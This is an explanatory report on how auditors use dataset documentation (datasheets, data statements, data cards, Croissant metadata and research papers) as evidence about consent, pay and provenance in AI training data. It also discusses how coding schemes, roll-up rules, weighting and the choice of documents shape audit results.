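# Dataset documentation as audit evidence: using datasheets, data cards and papers to assess AI training data

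## What dataset documentation is and how an audit uses it

Dataset documentation is whatever the makers of a dataset publish about it, including the research paper that introduces it, the project website, its data repository page, and sometimes a form designed for the purpose, such as a datasheet. A training dataset is the collection of text, images, recordings or other records that developers use to fit a machine learning model. Auditors read the documentation to find out how the makers got the data and treated the people involved, and to compare datasets on these points.

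Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the speakers in a speech dataset consented to their part in it. In the dataset's paper, the makers write that they recruited volunteers, who all gave consent before recording. The website has a download link and a licence. The auditor has no consent form, has never talked to a speaker, and would learn nothing about consent from the audio files, in which people read sentences aloud. An auditor who enters "yes" under consent is therefore relying on the makers' account, without having verified whether the speakers consented, to what, or how freely. Consent matters here because a voice can reveal a person's identity, health and emotional state, as Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues note in *TEDI* (2025), an audit of the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices.

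### People and terms

The makers design a dataset, gather the records and release it. Data subjects are the people in the dataset. For McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), writing in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, they include both the people who produced a text and the people it is about, so a neighbour whom a speaker gossips about on tape is also a data subject. Data workers collect, transcribe, label or check the records, often through a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Someone paid to read sentences into a phone is both a data subject and a data worker. Users are the developers and researchers who train or test models on the dataset.

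Consent is a data subject's agreement to the collection and use of their data. Notice is weaker, meaning only that the makers told people about the collection. How makers could obtain consent depends a good deal on where the material came from. McMillan-Major and Bender distinguish elicited data, which people produce at the makers' request, from found data, which people produced for their own purposes and the makers gathered afterwards. Makers can give a consent form to each volunteer they record in a laboratory, but if they download thousands of online videos, they have usually had no contact with anyone in them.

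In an ethics review, a body such as a university's institutional review board examines how a project treats people. A licence sets the terms on which others may use the dataset, but it is not evidence that any speaker agreed to anything. Provenance is where the data came from and what people and software have done to it since.

### The kinds of document

The best-known format designed for documenting datasets is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A first draft circulated in March 2018, and *Communications of the ACM* published the article in 2021. The datasheet's questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing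 (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution, and maintenance.

Most of what the auditor of the speech dataset wants is in the questions about the collection process. The makers have to explain whether and how they notified individuals and got their consent, and whether those individuals could later revoke it. They should also reproduce or link to the exact language they used for both notice and consent, so a full answer would give the auditor much more than one sentence in a paper. Other questions in this group cover ethics review and its outcome, who collected the data, and how much the makers paid them. The questions about distribution cover licensing and, separately, any restrictions that third parties have placed on the underlying records.

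Other researchers have adapted the datasheet to particular fields. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and 178 studies and wrote extra questions for speech. The first is whether the dataset's name accurately describes its contents.

Data statements come from linguistics. Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed them in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, at about the same time as datasheets. The third version of the form, from 2024, has 17 elements. Several cover topics that a general datasheet covers in little detail, such as which varieties of a language the dataset contains and who the speakers and annotators are, and one covers disclosure and ethical review. McMillan-Major and Bender expect the readers to include regulators, procurers and advocates for affected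 communities. They also tell dataset makers to state explicitly when they don't know something, which would make an auditor's work much easier if they did so.

A data card is shorter and more structured. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022, *Data Cards*) developed the format over 24 months with twelve teams at a large technology company, who wrote 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes, from funding and access to labelling and fairness analyses, with questions at three levels of detail. "Telescope" questions are broad, such as whether the dataset contains sensitive human attributes. "Periscope" questions cover specifics, such as whether the makers collected each attribute intentionally. "Microscope" questions cover the reasons behind the decision. The teams found microscope questions the hardest to answer, because they had to put into words things they knew but had never written down.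 This is a problem for auditors, because the circumstances in which people gave consent are largely known but unwritten in the same way.

Dataset nutrition labels are modelled on food labels. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype with seven modules, intended to give developers a quick overview of a dataset's "ingredients" before they build a model. In the second generation, which Chmielinski and colleagues describe in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), the reader first selects a use case and then sees the information relevant to it. The label is mainly for choosing data that suits a task, rather than for assessing the treatment of data subjects.

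*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers the people who label a dataset. It sets questions for five stages: formulating the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the annotations, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Dataset makers report the exact instructions annotators received, the risks of the task and whether annotators knew of them beforehand, the pay and any standard used to set it, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. The questions about risk and pay respond to poor working conditions. The paper cites surveys that put crowdworkers' median wage at roughly two dollars an hour, and one in which 94% had had work rejected or payment withheld.

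Many datasets have none of these forms of documentation, only a repository page and a paper written to present a method and convince reviewers. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) explains that Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing datasets and models, encourages its users to write dataset cards structured like datasheets, and that the data science platform Kaggle lets its users attach metadata. Both sites give dataset makers a lot of freedom in how they document their data.

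Unlike all of these, Croissant is meant mainly for software to read. Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, built this metadata format on Schema.org, the vocabulary websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file gives general facts about the dataset, lists its files, and describes how the records are structured and what the fields mean, so that a program can find and load the dataset. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the format, requires every Croissant file to include a name, a description, a creator, a publication date and a licence, among other things. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata.

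Croissant, though, has offered little on consent. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for responsible AI, adds 20 properties, including known biases, annotator demographics and sensitive personal information. None is devoted to data subjects' consent, ethics review or pay. Version 1.1 of the core format, from January 2026, lets makers record which people or programs derived each file from which source, and attach standard tags for permitted uses, such as "Non-Commercial Use". Such a tag shows what the consent allows, but not how the makers obtained it. A repository can also generate a Croissant file from an existing data card, in which case the file does not independently confirm what the card says.

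### Who writes the documents, and what for

With few exceptions, the people who make a dataset also write its documentation. One exception is Gebru and colleagues, who wrote sample datasheets for two well-known datasets that other people had made, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They picked these largely because the original creators had documented them so well that the answers were easy to find, so they still relied on what the creators had chosen to publish.

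Most dataset documentation is voluntary. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 publications on documentation tools, reports that the United States has no concrete federal guidelines on which form to use and no oversight of compliance. It cites earlier work on Hugging Face, which found that the most popular datasets generally had completed cards but the vast majority of datasets did not. Where makers had filled in a card, they gave far more detail on the data's structure and function than on social and ethical matters.

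Some dataset documentation is now compulsory. Laws oblige certain developers to publish summaries of their training data, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submitted to its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets. Reviewers will see a flag on submissions without it, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). Authors can use NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a form with prompts on ethics review for medical data, the licences of source datasets and the compensation of crowdworkers. The form goes further than the 20 properties of 2024, but the dataset's makers still supply the answers.

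Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to get dataset makers to reflect on what they were doing while they could still change it, and to give users the information they need to choose a suitable dataset. They hoped that policy makers and data subjects might benefit too, but stated that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

Auditors use the form for a job its designers disclaimed. The drafting choices reflect the designers' different aim, and some of them get in an auditor's way. The designers worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, but an audit comparing a hundred datasets almost has to reduce the answers to yes or no. They also told dataset makers to omit questions that do not apply. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that makers would not have to make legal judgements.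 Theyeliminated the separate section on legal and ethical considerations and spread out its questions, because product teams tended to skip them when they were grouped together. These choices are sensible for getting busy teams to write something useful.

### From the document to the dataset

Audit evidence is information an auditor relies on to support a finding, and documentation can serve this purpose. Hutiri and colleagues use papers, datasheets and websites "as evidence" about datasets, but leave the final judgement on the dataset to an auditor. An auditor can use this evidence to judge three different objects, which are easy to confuse.

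An audit of a speech dataset can concern three things: the document, the collection process and the data. Anyone with the paper can check whether it contains a sentence about consent. The collection process includes what the makers told the speakers, what the speakers agreed to and whether they could have refused. These are past events, which leave traces in forms, emails, payment records and people's memories. The data consists of the recordings and transcripts. An auditor with access can search the transcripts for telephone numbers or slurs without relying on the makers' account.

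Auditors turn to documents because some facts about how a dataset was made, such as whether speakers consented, cannot be detected in the recordings. Pushkarna and colleagues designed data cards to emphasise information that readers cannot infer from the data. Licences differ from consent because publishing the terms grants permission as well as reporting it, so the document itself largely establishes the licence. However, a dataset's makers can only license material they have the rights to.

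To get from the sentence in the paper to the conclusion that the speakers consented, the auditor needs four premises:

1. The auditor read the right documents. A datasheet in the repository may contain the consent form, or a correction to the paper.
2. Another reader would answer alike. If the paper had only the word "volunteers", one reader might take it for consent and another might not.
3. The mention stands for the property of interest. The speakers may have agreed to a university study when the auditor's concern is commercial voice cloning. Pay has the same problem: in a study that Díaz and colleagues cite, the median hourly wage on Amazon Mechanical Turk was $3.76, but $2.83 once the researchers counted unpaid work such as searching for tasks. A maker could report the higher figure quite honestly.
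4. The statement is true. Makers can be wrong about their own datasets without any intent to deceive. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy a finished data card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which produced "identical but inaccurate responses".

So the dataset has the property: its speakers consented, in the sense that the auditor cares about.

Each premise is plausible, and all four may well hold for a careful paper, but the argument requires all of them. An auditor who is 90% sure of each, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9 to the fourth power). The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false, since speakers may have consented even if the auditor misread the paper, but in that case the paper doesn't support the conclusion.

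A "no" needs a different argument. If the auditor finds nothing about consent, there is no statement to interpret or to check. It still matters that the auditor read the right documents and that another reader would also have found nothing. To conclude that the speakers did not consent, the auditor must then add a further premise:

5. Makers who had obtained consent would have said so.

This claim is about authors' habits, so it is more plausible for some properties and some kinds of document than for others. A team filling in a datasheet has to consider a direct question about consent, whereas a team writing a short conference paper may leave consent out to make room for error rates, even if every speaker signed a consent form.

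## Turning documents into comparable answers

Teams document their datasets differently. One reports hourly pay in an appendix, while another describes its microphones at length and mentions the speakers once. To compare datasets, an auditor sets a list of questions in advance, uses each dataset's documentation to answer all of them, and records the answers in a table. Researchers call this process coding and each question an indicator. The auditor's choice of questions, permitted answers and rule for combining the answers can change which datasets rate well, even when the documentation stays the same.

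Hutiri and colleagues published a scheme of this kind, Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators (TEDI), in May 2025. It has 143 indicators, compared with 19 and 39 in two earlier schemes.

### The questions

TEDI sorts its indicators into three levels. The first separates ethical indicators from trustworthiness indicators, following the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, which distinguish ethical principles from the requirements for putting them into practice. The second level divides the ethical indicators among four principles: autonomy, beneficence, justice and no-harm. These come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 US government document on research ethics, and from a later expansion of it in biomedical ethics. The trustworthiness indicators are divided into reliability, transparency and accountability, which come from the European guidelines. The third level has 20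 narrower categories, which differ considerably in size.

| Second level | Third-level categories, with the number of questions in each |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Consent (9), control (9) |
| Beneficence | Individual or collective benefit (5) |
| Justice | Representation (9), compensation (7), recruitment (6), participation conditions (8), fair treatment (7) |
| No-harm | Harmful content (7), privacy (9), ownership, licensing and attribution (6) |
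| Transparency | Provenance (12), metadata (10), annotations (12) |
| Reliability | Utility (4), dataset measurements (4), quality control (7), maintenance (3) |
| Accountability | Audit (2), standards (2) |

(The questions in the paper's appendix add up to 138, a few short of the stated 143.)

Most of the indicators come from existing documentation forms (such as datasheets and CrowdWorkSheets), research on measuring datasets, or guidelines on good practice. Hutiri and colleagues checked the indicators in informal interviews with people who had collected data.

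Each indicator starts as a short phrase, such as "voluntary consent", and then becomes a question about the documentation. Nearly all the questions open with the words "Does the document mention". Slightly shortened, the nine on consent ask whether the document mentions:

1. that data subjects gave consent
2. that the consent is voluntary
3. that it is informed
4. that it is meaningful
5. if people can revoke consent while collection is under way
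6. if they can revoke it afterwards
7. if the makers remove people who did not consent
8. if there is a service-level agreement for revocation requests, such as a deadline for acting on them
9. if the way of obtaining consent suits the context and cultural norms

The questions are worded so that anyone who doubts an answer can look for the sentence behind it. If an auditor asked "Is the consent meaningful?", each reader would give an opinion. However, a "yes" describes only the document and doesn't establish whether the makers met the standard. The switch from "that" to "if" halfway down the list also affects what a "yes" means. Read literally, a document stating that nobody can withdraw their recordings earns a "yes" on question 6, just like one stating that everyone can.

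### The four answers

A coder can answer "not applicable", "no", "yes", or "yes with evidence or justification". Hutiri and colleagues treat "yes" as a positive signal. A "no" means only that the coder found no information, and they treat it as no signal.

They illustrate the fourth answer with voluntary consent. If the makers write that consent was voluntary, the coder enters "yes". If they also reproduce the message that data subjects received, the answer becomes "yes with evidence or justification". An auditor could then read the message and judge whether people were free to refuse.

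Even a short description of a real dataset can leave a coder unsure. Hutiri and colleagues use Common Voice, a large speech dataset of donated voice recordings, as their example of volunteer crowdsourcing. Their example of paid crowdsourcing is Charades, a collection of videos of everyday household activities. They describe each dataset in about a line. An audit would use the datasets' own papers and websites, but a coder can ask the same questions of these short descriptions.

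| Dataset | Question | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Data subjects gave consent? | "crowdsourced data from volunteers" | "Yes" only if volunteering counts as a mention of consent |
| Common Voice | Consent is voluntary? | "on a voluntary basis" | "Yes", without evidence |
| Common Voice | Consent is informed? | None | "No" |
| Common Voice | Compensation for data work? | "volunteers" | Probably "not applicable" |
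| Charades | Compensation for data work? | "got paid for their contribution" | "Yes", without evidence |
| Charades | Compensation is benchmarked? | None | "No" |

These answers are based only on the descriptions, and the datasets' own documents may well support better ones. The Common Voice rows show how much the coder has to decide. The passage never uses the word "consent", yet a coder could reasonably record that consent was voluntary while being unsure whether anyone gave it. The pay question is also ambiguous, since "volunteers" could mean that no pay was due, or could count as a statement that the makers didn't pay people. For Charades, the single "yes" would be the same whether the workers got fifty cents or fifty dollars.

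### Choosing the 114 datasets

Hutiri and colleagues applied TEDI to datasets that contain human voices, including videos in which people happen to talk or sing. They searched by keyword and by task on PapersWithCode, a website that linked machine learning papers to code and datasets. They kept the 77 datasets that contained a human voice and had more than ten Google Scholar citations on 30 August 2024.

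The other 37 came from two further steps. One step added datasets that the first 77 papers had discussed as related work or used in their evaluations. The other added datasets by judgement: some were too recent to have gathered citations, and others were popular in text-to-speech, a field where makers often publish little or no documentation and nothing a researcher could cite.

This is a sensible way to find the datasets that researchers use, but it isn't a random sample, so the percentages describe these 114 datasets and have no margin of error for speech data in general. The citation rule favours older datasets, some of which predate datasheets by years, such as IEMOCAP, a still heavily used dataset of emotional speech from 2008. The search also missed many video collections that contain speech but that nobody has used for speech processing. Hutiri and colleagues expect most of those to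 come from YouTube and to resemble the scraped datasets they examined. No such search can find data that companies collect for their own models and never describe in public.

### How the makers got the data

The coders also sorted the methods used to collect each dataset into seven types with 25 subtypes, extending an earlier list of five. They classified the dataset's primary material, secondary material and annotations separately. In a dataset of audiobooks, for example, the recordings are the primary material, the text of the book is secondary, and transcriptions added later are annotations.

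| Method | What it means | Primary | Secondary | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | Downloaded from the internet in bulk | 30% | 5% | – |
| Derived | Taken from an existing dataset | 25% | 52% | 36% |
| Direct collection | Gathered from, or labelled by, people the team knows | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| Crowdsourced | Gathered from, or with the help of, people the team typically does not know | 11% | 5% | 23% |
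| Sampling | Selected by an explicit or implicit strategy | 8% | 17% | 13% |
| Proprietary | Owned by the collectors, or held by them as what they believe is lawful custody | 7% | 2% | – |
| Synthetic | Generated artificially | 2% | 3% | 28% |
| Unspecified | – | – | – | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a team can combine methods. For example, Ego4D, a dataset of first-person videos, used both direct collection and paid crowdsourcing.

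Datasets of up to ten hours mostly come from direct collection, often in a laboratory, while scraping dominates beyond a thousand hours. Two exceptions are Common Voice, which has more than 30,000 hours from volunteers, and Golos, a Russian speech dataset of 1,240 hours, about 90% of which came through a crowdsourcing platform. Hutiri and colleagues therefore argue that large datasets can be built without scraping. Two or three cases do show that this is possible, but they are little evidence of what it costs.

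### One "yes" for a whole category

Hutiri and colleagues coded 114 datasets at TEDI's third level, by category, rather than answering each of its 143 questions, because they expected to find little detail in the documents. A category got a "yes" if the documentation allowed a "yes" to any question in it. They call the result the most optimistic picture of the documentation and leave the question-by-question analysis to future work.

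A rule for combining several answers into one is often called a roll-up rule. Three invented datasets illustrate its effect. The makers of dataset A write only that all speakers gave consent. The makers of dataset B answer all nine consent questions. The makers of dataset C downloaded videos without asking anyone, but promise to remove people who turn out not to have consented, which answers question 7.

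| Dataset | Questions met | Any "yes" is enough | Question 1 is required | All nine are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 9 (11%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 9 of 9 (100%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1 of 9 (11%) | Yes | No | No |

Under TEDI's rule, all three datasets get a "yes" for consent, so an auditor could report that 100% of them address it. Requiring all nine answers would cut the figure to 33%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "100% address consent" will probably imagine three datasets like B. Dataset C is the most awkward case, since its documentation counts as addressing consent by admitting that some people may not have consented.

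The rule also makes a "yes" more likely for categories with more questions. Suppose each question has an independent 10% chance of a "yes". A category with two questions, such as audit, then gets a "yes" 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), compared with 61% for consent, which has nine questions, and 72% for annotations, which has twelve. Some of the gap between two categories can therefore come from how many questions TEDI's designers wrote for each. The true effect is probably smaller, because a team that discusses one aspect of consent is more likely to discuss another.

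The rule gives an upper bound for any single category. If a fifth of datasets get a "yes" for consent, at most a fifth can mention any one item on the list, such as that consent was voluntary or that it was informed. Low figures from TEDI are therefore more informative than high ones.

### What the coders found

For several of the ethical categories, very few datasets provide any information. Ownership, licensing and attribution is the only ethical category that more than half the datasets address, and mentioning a licence was enough for a "yes". Datasets do better on the trustworthiness categories. The vast majority have something on utility, meaning how well the data serves a task, because researchers often release a dataset to present a new method and have to report results. Few makers explain how they would remove a record or retire the dataset.

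The differences between collection methods are large:

- For scraped, sampled and synthetic datasets, the documents contain almost nothing on ethical matters beyond licensing.
- Consent and privacy are conspicuously absent for scraped and derived datasets.
- More than half the crowdsourced datasets have something on control, for instance a pilot of the task or labels that people chose for themselves.
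- Just over half the crowdsourced datasets have something on compensation, though mostly only whether participants received any.
- More than half the directly collected datasets, and just under half the crowdsourced ones, address representation, meaning which groups of people the data covers.
- Only a few datasets report an independent ethics review or the use of external standards, and all of them come from direct collection.

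Some of these groups are small. Crowdsourcing accounts for 11% of primary material, or about a dozen datasets, so "just over half" may mean seven. Sampling one or two different datasets could have changed that figure noticeably. The figure for scraped datasets, which is close to zero, is firmer because that group has about 34 datasets.

The comparison is also not entirely fair, because a team that records people in a laboratory has more to report than one that downloads videos. The laboratory team has to recruit participants, tell them what to do and often pay them. A team that downloads videos has no participants to pay or to pilot a task with, although it may still pay annotators. This explains part of the gap on compensation, but it is a much weaker excuse on consent and privacy. Downloaded videos also contain people's faces and voices, and the makers could at least explain why they did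 not ask for consent.

Derived datasets are harder to interpret. Most of those in the corpus are subsets of older collections, most often LibriVox, a project in which volunteers record audiobooks. A subset's creators may never have dealt with the speakers, so any record of consent would be in the parent collection's documents.

### Earlier schemes

Earlier studies made different choices from TEDI. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first presented at a conference in 2023, used the simplest form of coding. Their Documentation Test Sheet has 39 fields, mostly adapted from datasheets, and each is marked 1 if the information is there, 0 if it is missing, and "NA" if the field does not apply. They checked 25 popular datasets on each of four repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They read only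 the page from which a user downloads the data, reasoning that this page reflects how people use a dataset.

Of the 100 datasets, 38 concerned people, and among these the field for individuals' consent averaged 0.05, or about two datasets. A licence or terms of use appeared for 79 of the 100, and information about ethical review for one. The study assessed download pages and left out the papers, so it would count consent reported only in a paper as missing.

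The results also depended heavily on the repositories' forms. Every dataset on OpenML and UC Irvine had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences largely to whether a repository includes the relevant field in its metadata. Some of the differences an auditor finds between datasets on different sites will therefore reflect the sites' forms.

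*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) adapts its rubric from data curation, the discipline in which librarians and archivists manage data throughout its life. The rubric has 19 elements, ranging from the dataset's purpose to its environmental footprint, each assessed at two levels. The coder first decides whether the documentation passes or fails a minimum standard. If it passes, the coder grades it against a standard of excellence as "full", "partial" or "none".

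To meet the minimum standard for "ethicality", a dataset's makers must discuss why the benefits of creating it outweigh the harms and, if it concerns people, discuss informed consent. To meet the standard of excellence, they must go beyond the usual ethics checklists, for example by describing methods they rejected because of possible harm. None of the 19 elements is specifically about pay.

TEDI's rubric uses pass marks and grades to measure how much a dataset's makers discussed, and its instructions state that coders are not assessing the quality of the documentation. An element passes if the makers discuss it at all, in any way and at any length. It is graded "full" if they discuss every aspect listed under the standard of excellence. Makers get credit for reflecting on their choices as well as for reporting facts. Both levels also leave much to the coder's judgment. For one dataset, three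 readers graded the same discussion of ethics as "full", "partial" and "none".

The three schemes would treat the same sentence differently. In the earlier example, a speech dataset's paper states that all speakers consented before recording. With TEDI, the coder answers "yes" to the first consent question, and the roll-up rule extends that answer to the category. With the curation rubric, the sentence probably earns a pass for ethicality because any discussion is enough, even though the written criterion also calls for weighing benefits against harms. It would get "none" for excellence. On the Documentation Test Sheet, it scores 0 unless the dataset's makers repeated it on the download page.

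Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues revised the rubric to 18 elements in a second paper, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), and applied it to datasets from the conference's datasets and benchmarks track. In the final round, four reviewers assessed 30 datasets published from 2021 to 2023, with two reviewers coding each. All 30 passed the elements on the dataset's purpose and its suitability for that purpose. None passed on environmental footprint or on "context awareness", which requires the makers to reflect on how their position and perspective shaped the data. Fewer than 20% reached even "partial" for excellence in ethicality.

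The documentation seemed to get worse. The median dataset passed 78% of the elements in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, while the conference was adding requirements. With ten datasets a year, this is weak evidence of a decline, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement.

More recent figures from the same track look much better, but they aren't comparable because they measure only whether a Croissant file is available, regardless of its contents. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 (86%) had a Croissant file that a program could retrieve. Almost all the others had no public address for their data.

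Coding by hand is slow. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed between 35 minutes and two hours per dataset, and about an hour on average once they had practice. Later researchers have used language models for part of the work. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) presents a rubric for ten aspects of data quality. The rubric's designers applied it by hand to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track and used a language model to apply it to papers from various other conferences. Hutiri and colleagues also see TEDI's narrow questions as suited to automation.

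### Adding the answers up

Anyone with a table of answers will be tempted to reduce each row to one number. In general form, the score is

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where x is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", w is the weight of each question, and n is the number of questions that apply. A plain average sets every weight to 1. That can look like a refusal to take sides, but it is a decision that all the questions matter equally.

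Rondina and colleagues calculate the score as a plain average, so each missing field lowers it by the same amount. Their 39 fields include pair plots, which chart each variable in the data against every other, and an analysis of how the dataset might affect its data subjects. No dataset in the study had either. For a dataset about people to which all the fields apply, consent counts for one thirty-ninth of the total, or 2.6%. Its makers could leave out consent and offset the loss by providing a digital object identifier, a permanent reference code for the data.

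The pass rates in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* are unweighted too, so environmental footprint counts as much as ethicality. No dataset passed on footprint or context awareness, so a dataset that passed every other element would have scored 16 out of 18, or 89%. The best dataset scored 86%, which means it passed nearly every element that any dataset in the sample passed, although a reader might take the score to mean a good paper with some gaps.

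Hutiri and colleagues report their results by category, which avoids giving more weight to categories with more questions. If someone summed the answers to TEDI's questions instead, annotations, with 12 questions, would count for a third more than consent, with 9. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose dataset P meets all 9 consent questions and 2 of the 12 on annotations, while dataset Q meets none on consent and all 12 on annotations. Q ranks higher on the sum, 12 to 11, but P ranks higher if the two categories count equally.

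| Way of scoring | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions count equally | 52% | 57% |
| The two categories count equally | 58% | 50% |
| One "yes" is enough for a category | 100% | 50% |

Q wins under the first rule and P under the other two, with no change in the documents.

A sum also lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. That is reasonable for some properties, since a user may well accept thinner metadata in return for better quality control. It is much less reasonable for consent, because no amount of detail about the annotation process makes up for recording people against their will. An auditor who takes this view can make consent a condition, so that a dataset whose documentation doesn't mention it gets no total, or can publish the category scores separately and let readers weigh them.

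The right weights depend on the purpose. A company that wants to clone voices needs to know what the speakers agreed to, while a researcher comparing transcription systems may care most about how the makers split the data into training and test sets. Rondina and colleagues suggest testing their fields with different kinds of users to find out which fields to prioritize.

Scores are also harder to compare when some questions don't apply to every dataset. Five fields on the Documentation Test Sheet concern only data about people, so the score for a dataset of weather readings can be averaged over 34 fields instead of 39. Dataset makers rarely fill in those five, so the weather dataset can score higher than a dataset of interviews that is equally well documented on the other 34.

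## Which documents belong to a dataset

All these scores also depend on how much the coder read. Rondina and colleagues, for example, checked download pages but not papers. The documentation scope is the set of documents an auditor reads for one dataset or model. Drawing conclusions about a dataset from its documents assumes, first, that the auditor chose those documents well.

Deciding which documents belong to a dataset is hard because the information about it is often scattered. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which traces the ancestry of datasets used for post-training (refining a language model after its main training), found provenance information spread across academic papers, Hugging Face repositories and technical blogs. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on extracting Croissant metadata automatically, reports that collection methods, annotator demographics and known biases appear only in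 the papers that introduced the datasets. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found no data card for 71.52% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face.

### Following the links

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, measured how much the scope of the documentation matters. They audited 26 code-writing models from 10 publishers, rather than datasets. They started with each model's model card, the equivalent of a dataset's data card. The 77 documents also include dataset cards, technical papers, code repositories and the "organization cards" that publishers write about themselves. Many of the 20 aspects they scored concern training data, such as consent, privacy, licensing and the pay of data workers. An audit of datasets would face the same problem, though the size of the effect could well be different.

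Xu and colleagues represent the documentation as a graph whose nodes are publishers, models and documents. Its links show who published a model, which documents a model's page refers to, and how models are related, such as successive releases or a base model and its refined version. For each reference, the graph records whether it comes from a structured metadata field or the running text of the card, and whether the target is the publisher's own work or a third party's. These two distinctions define four scopes, each including the one before.

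| Scope | Documents read | Mean score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Model card only | 1.77 |
| L1 | Plus the publisher's own documents referenced in metadata | 2.58 |
| L2 | Plus the publisher's own documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| L3 | Plus third-party documents | 2.82 |

The score comes from five yes-or-no questions about each document and aspect:

1. Is there any mention of the aspect?
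2. Is there anything beyond an assertion that the aspect exists or that someone considered it?
3. Is there a specific object, process or party, rather than a general description?
4. Could a third party identify it from outside the document?
5. Is there something to verify, such as a link, an identifier, a figure or a named document?

The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". A document with the answers yes, yes, no, yes, yes scores 2. This scale is finer than recording "yes" for any mention, but it still measures disclosure rather than practice.

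Google's Gemma 4 31B, a language model, answered the questions and had to quote a passage for every "yes". A program confirmed that all 2,589 quotations occurred in the text, and further automatic checks changed only 6 of 1,447 scores. For technical papers, the model received only the tables and the passages that a keyword search found, so those scores are lower bounds. The link classifier also missed CodeGemma's technical report.

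Two doctoral students checked a sample of 230 scores without seeing the model's answers. On the 80 items that both students scored independently, they gave the same score 79% of the time, while the model matched them 69% of the time. On a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more heavily, the figures were 0.87 and 0.80. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two figures, but the 95% interval allows for a gap as large as 0.19. Across all 230 items, weighted to represent the full set, the model and the humans agreed exactly 76% of the time. That seems good enough for averages over hundreds of scores, but less so for a single score, since roughly a quarter would differ from a human's. The students used the same five questions as the model, so the check can't show whether the questions are good.

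### What a wider scope adds

Following the references reduced the share of model and aspect combinations with no evidence from 55% to 34%. More than three quarters of the rise in the mean came at L1, from links that a program can follow without interpreting prose. A tool also has to extract the evidence from the linked documents. One automatic inventory tool identified the technical paper for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but listed the model's energy consumption as missing, although the paper reports it as 131 megawatt-hours.

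The gains were uneven, and most of the aspects about people remained low.

| Aspect | Model card only | All documents | Models with no evidence in any document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 3.54 | 3.69 | 0% |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 | 31% |
| Informed consent | 0.50 | 1.08 | 77% |
| Fair wages | 0.00 | 1.04 | 73% |
| Legal employment | 0.23 | 0.96 | 58% |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 | 85% |

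On consent, 20 of the 26 models score 0 and four score 5, so the average represents hardly any of them. On wages, the StarCoder paper is the only document by a model's own publisher that scores 5. It reports an hourly rate of $7.30. The dataset card for HelpSteer, from the chip company NVIDIA, also scores 5. It names the standards that the labelling company Scale AI uses to set pay, but gives no amount.

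The HelpSteer card also accounts for the whole rise in the mean score for working conditions. It is the only document to score above 2 on that aspect, and only IBM's two Granite models benefit from it. Two scores of 5 spread over 26 models add 0.38 to the mean, which is the rise that Xu and colleagues report. But the card describes only the people who labelled one dataset, which IBM took from another company, so it is not evidence about anyone else who labelled data for Granite. Such third-party cards help move the Granite family from fourth place at L2 to first of ten at L3.

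The choice of documents also changes the apparent trend over time. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases within a model family and counted changes of three points or more on any aspect. They found 14 regressions, where the newer release disclosed less, and 7 improvements in the model cards alone, but 7 regressions and 16 improvements across all the documents. From their figures, at most one of the original 14 was still a regression of that size when all the documents were included. Publishers probably rewrote their cards and left the detail in the papers. Consistent with this, the size of the changes tracked differences in the cards' wording much more closely than the number of releases between two models.

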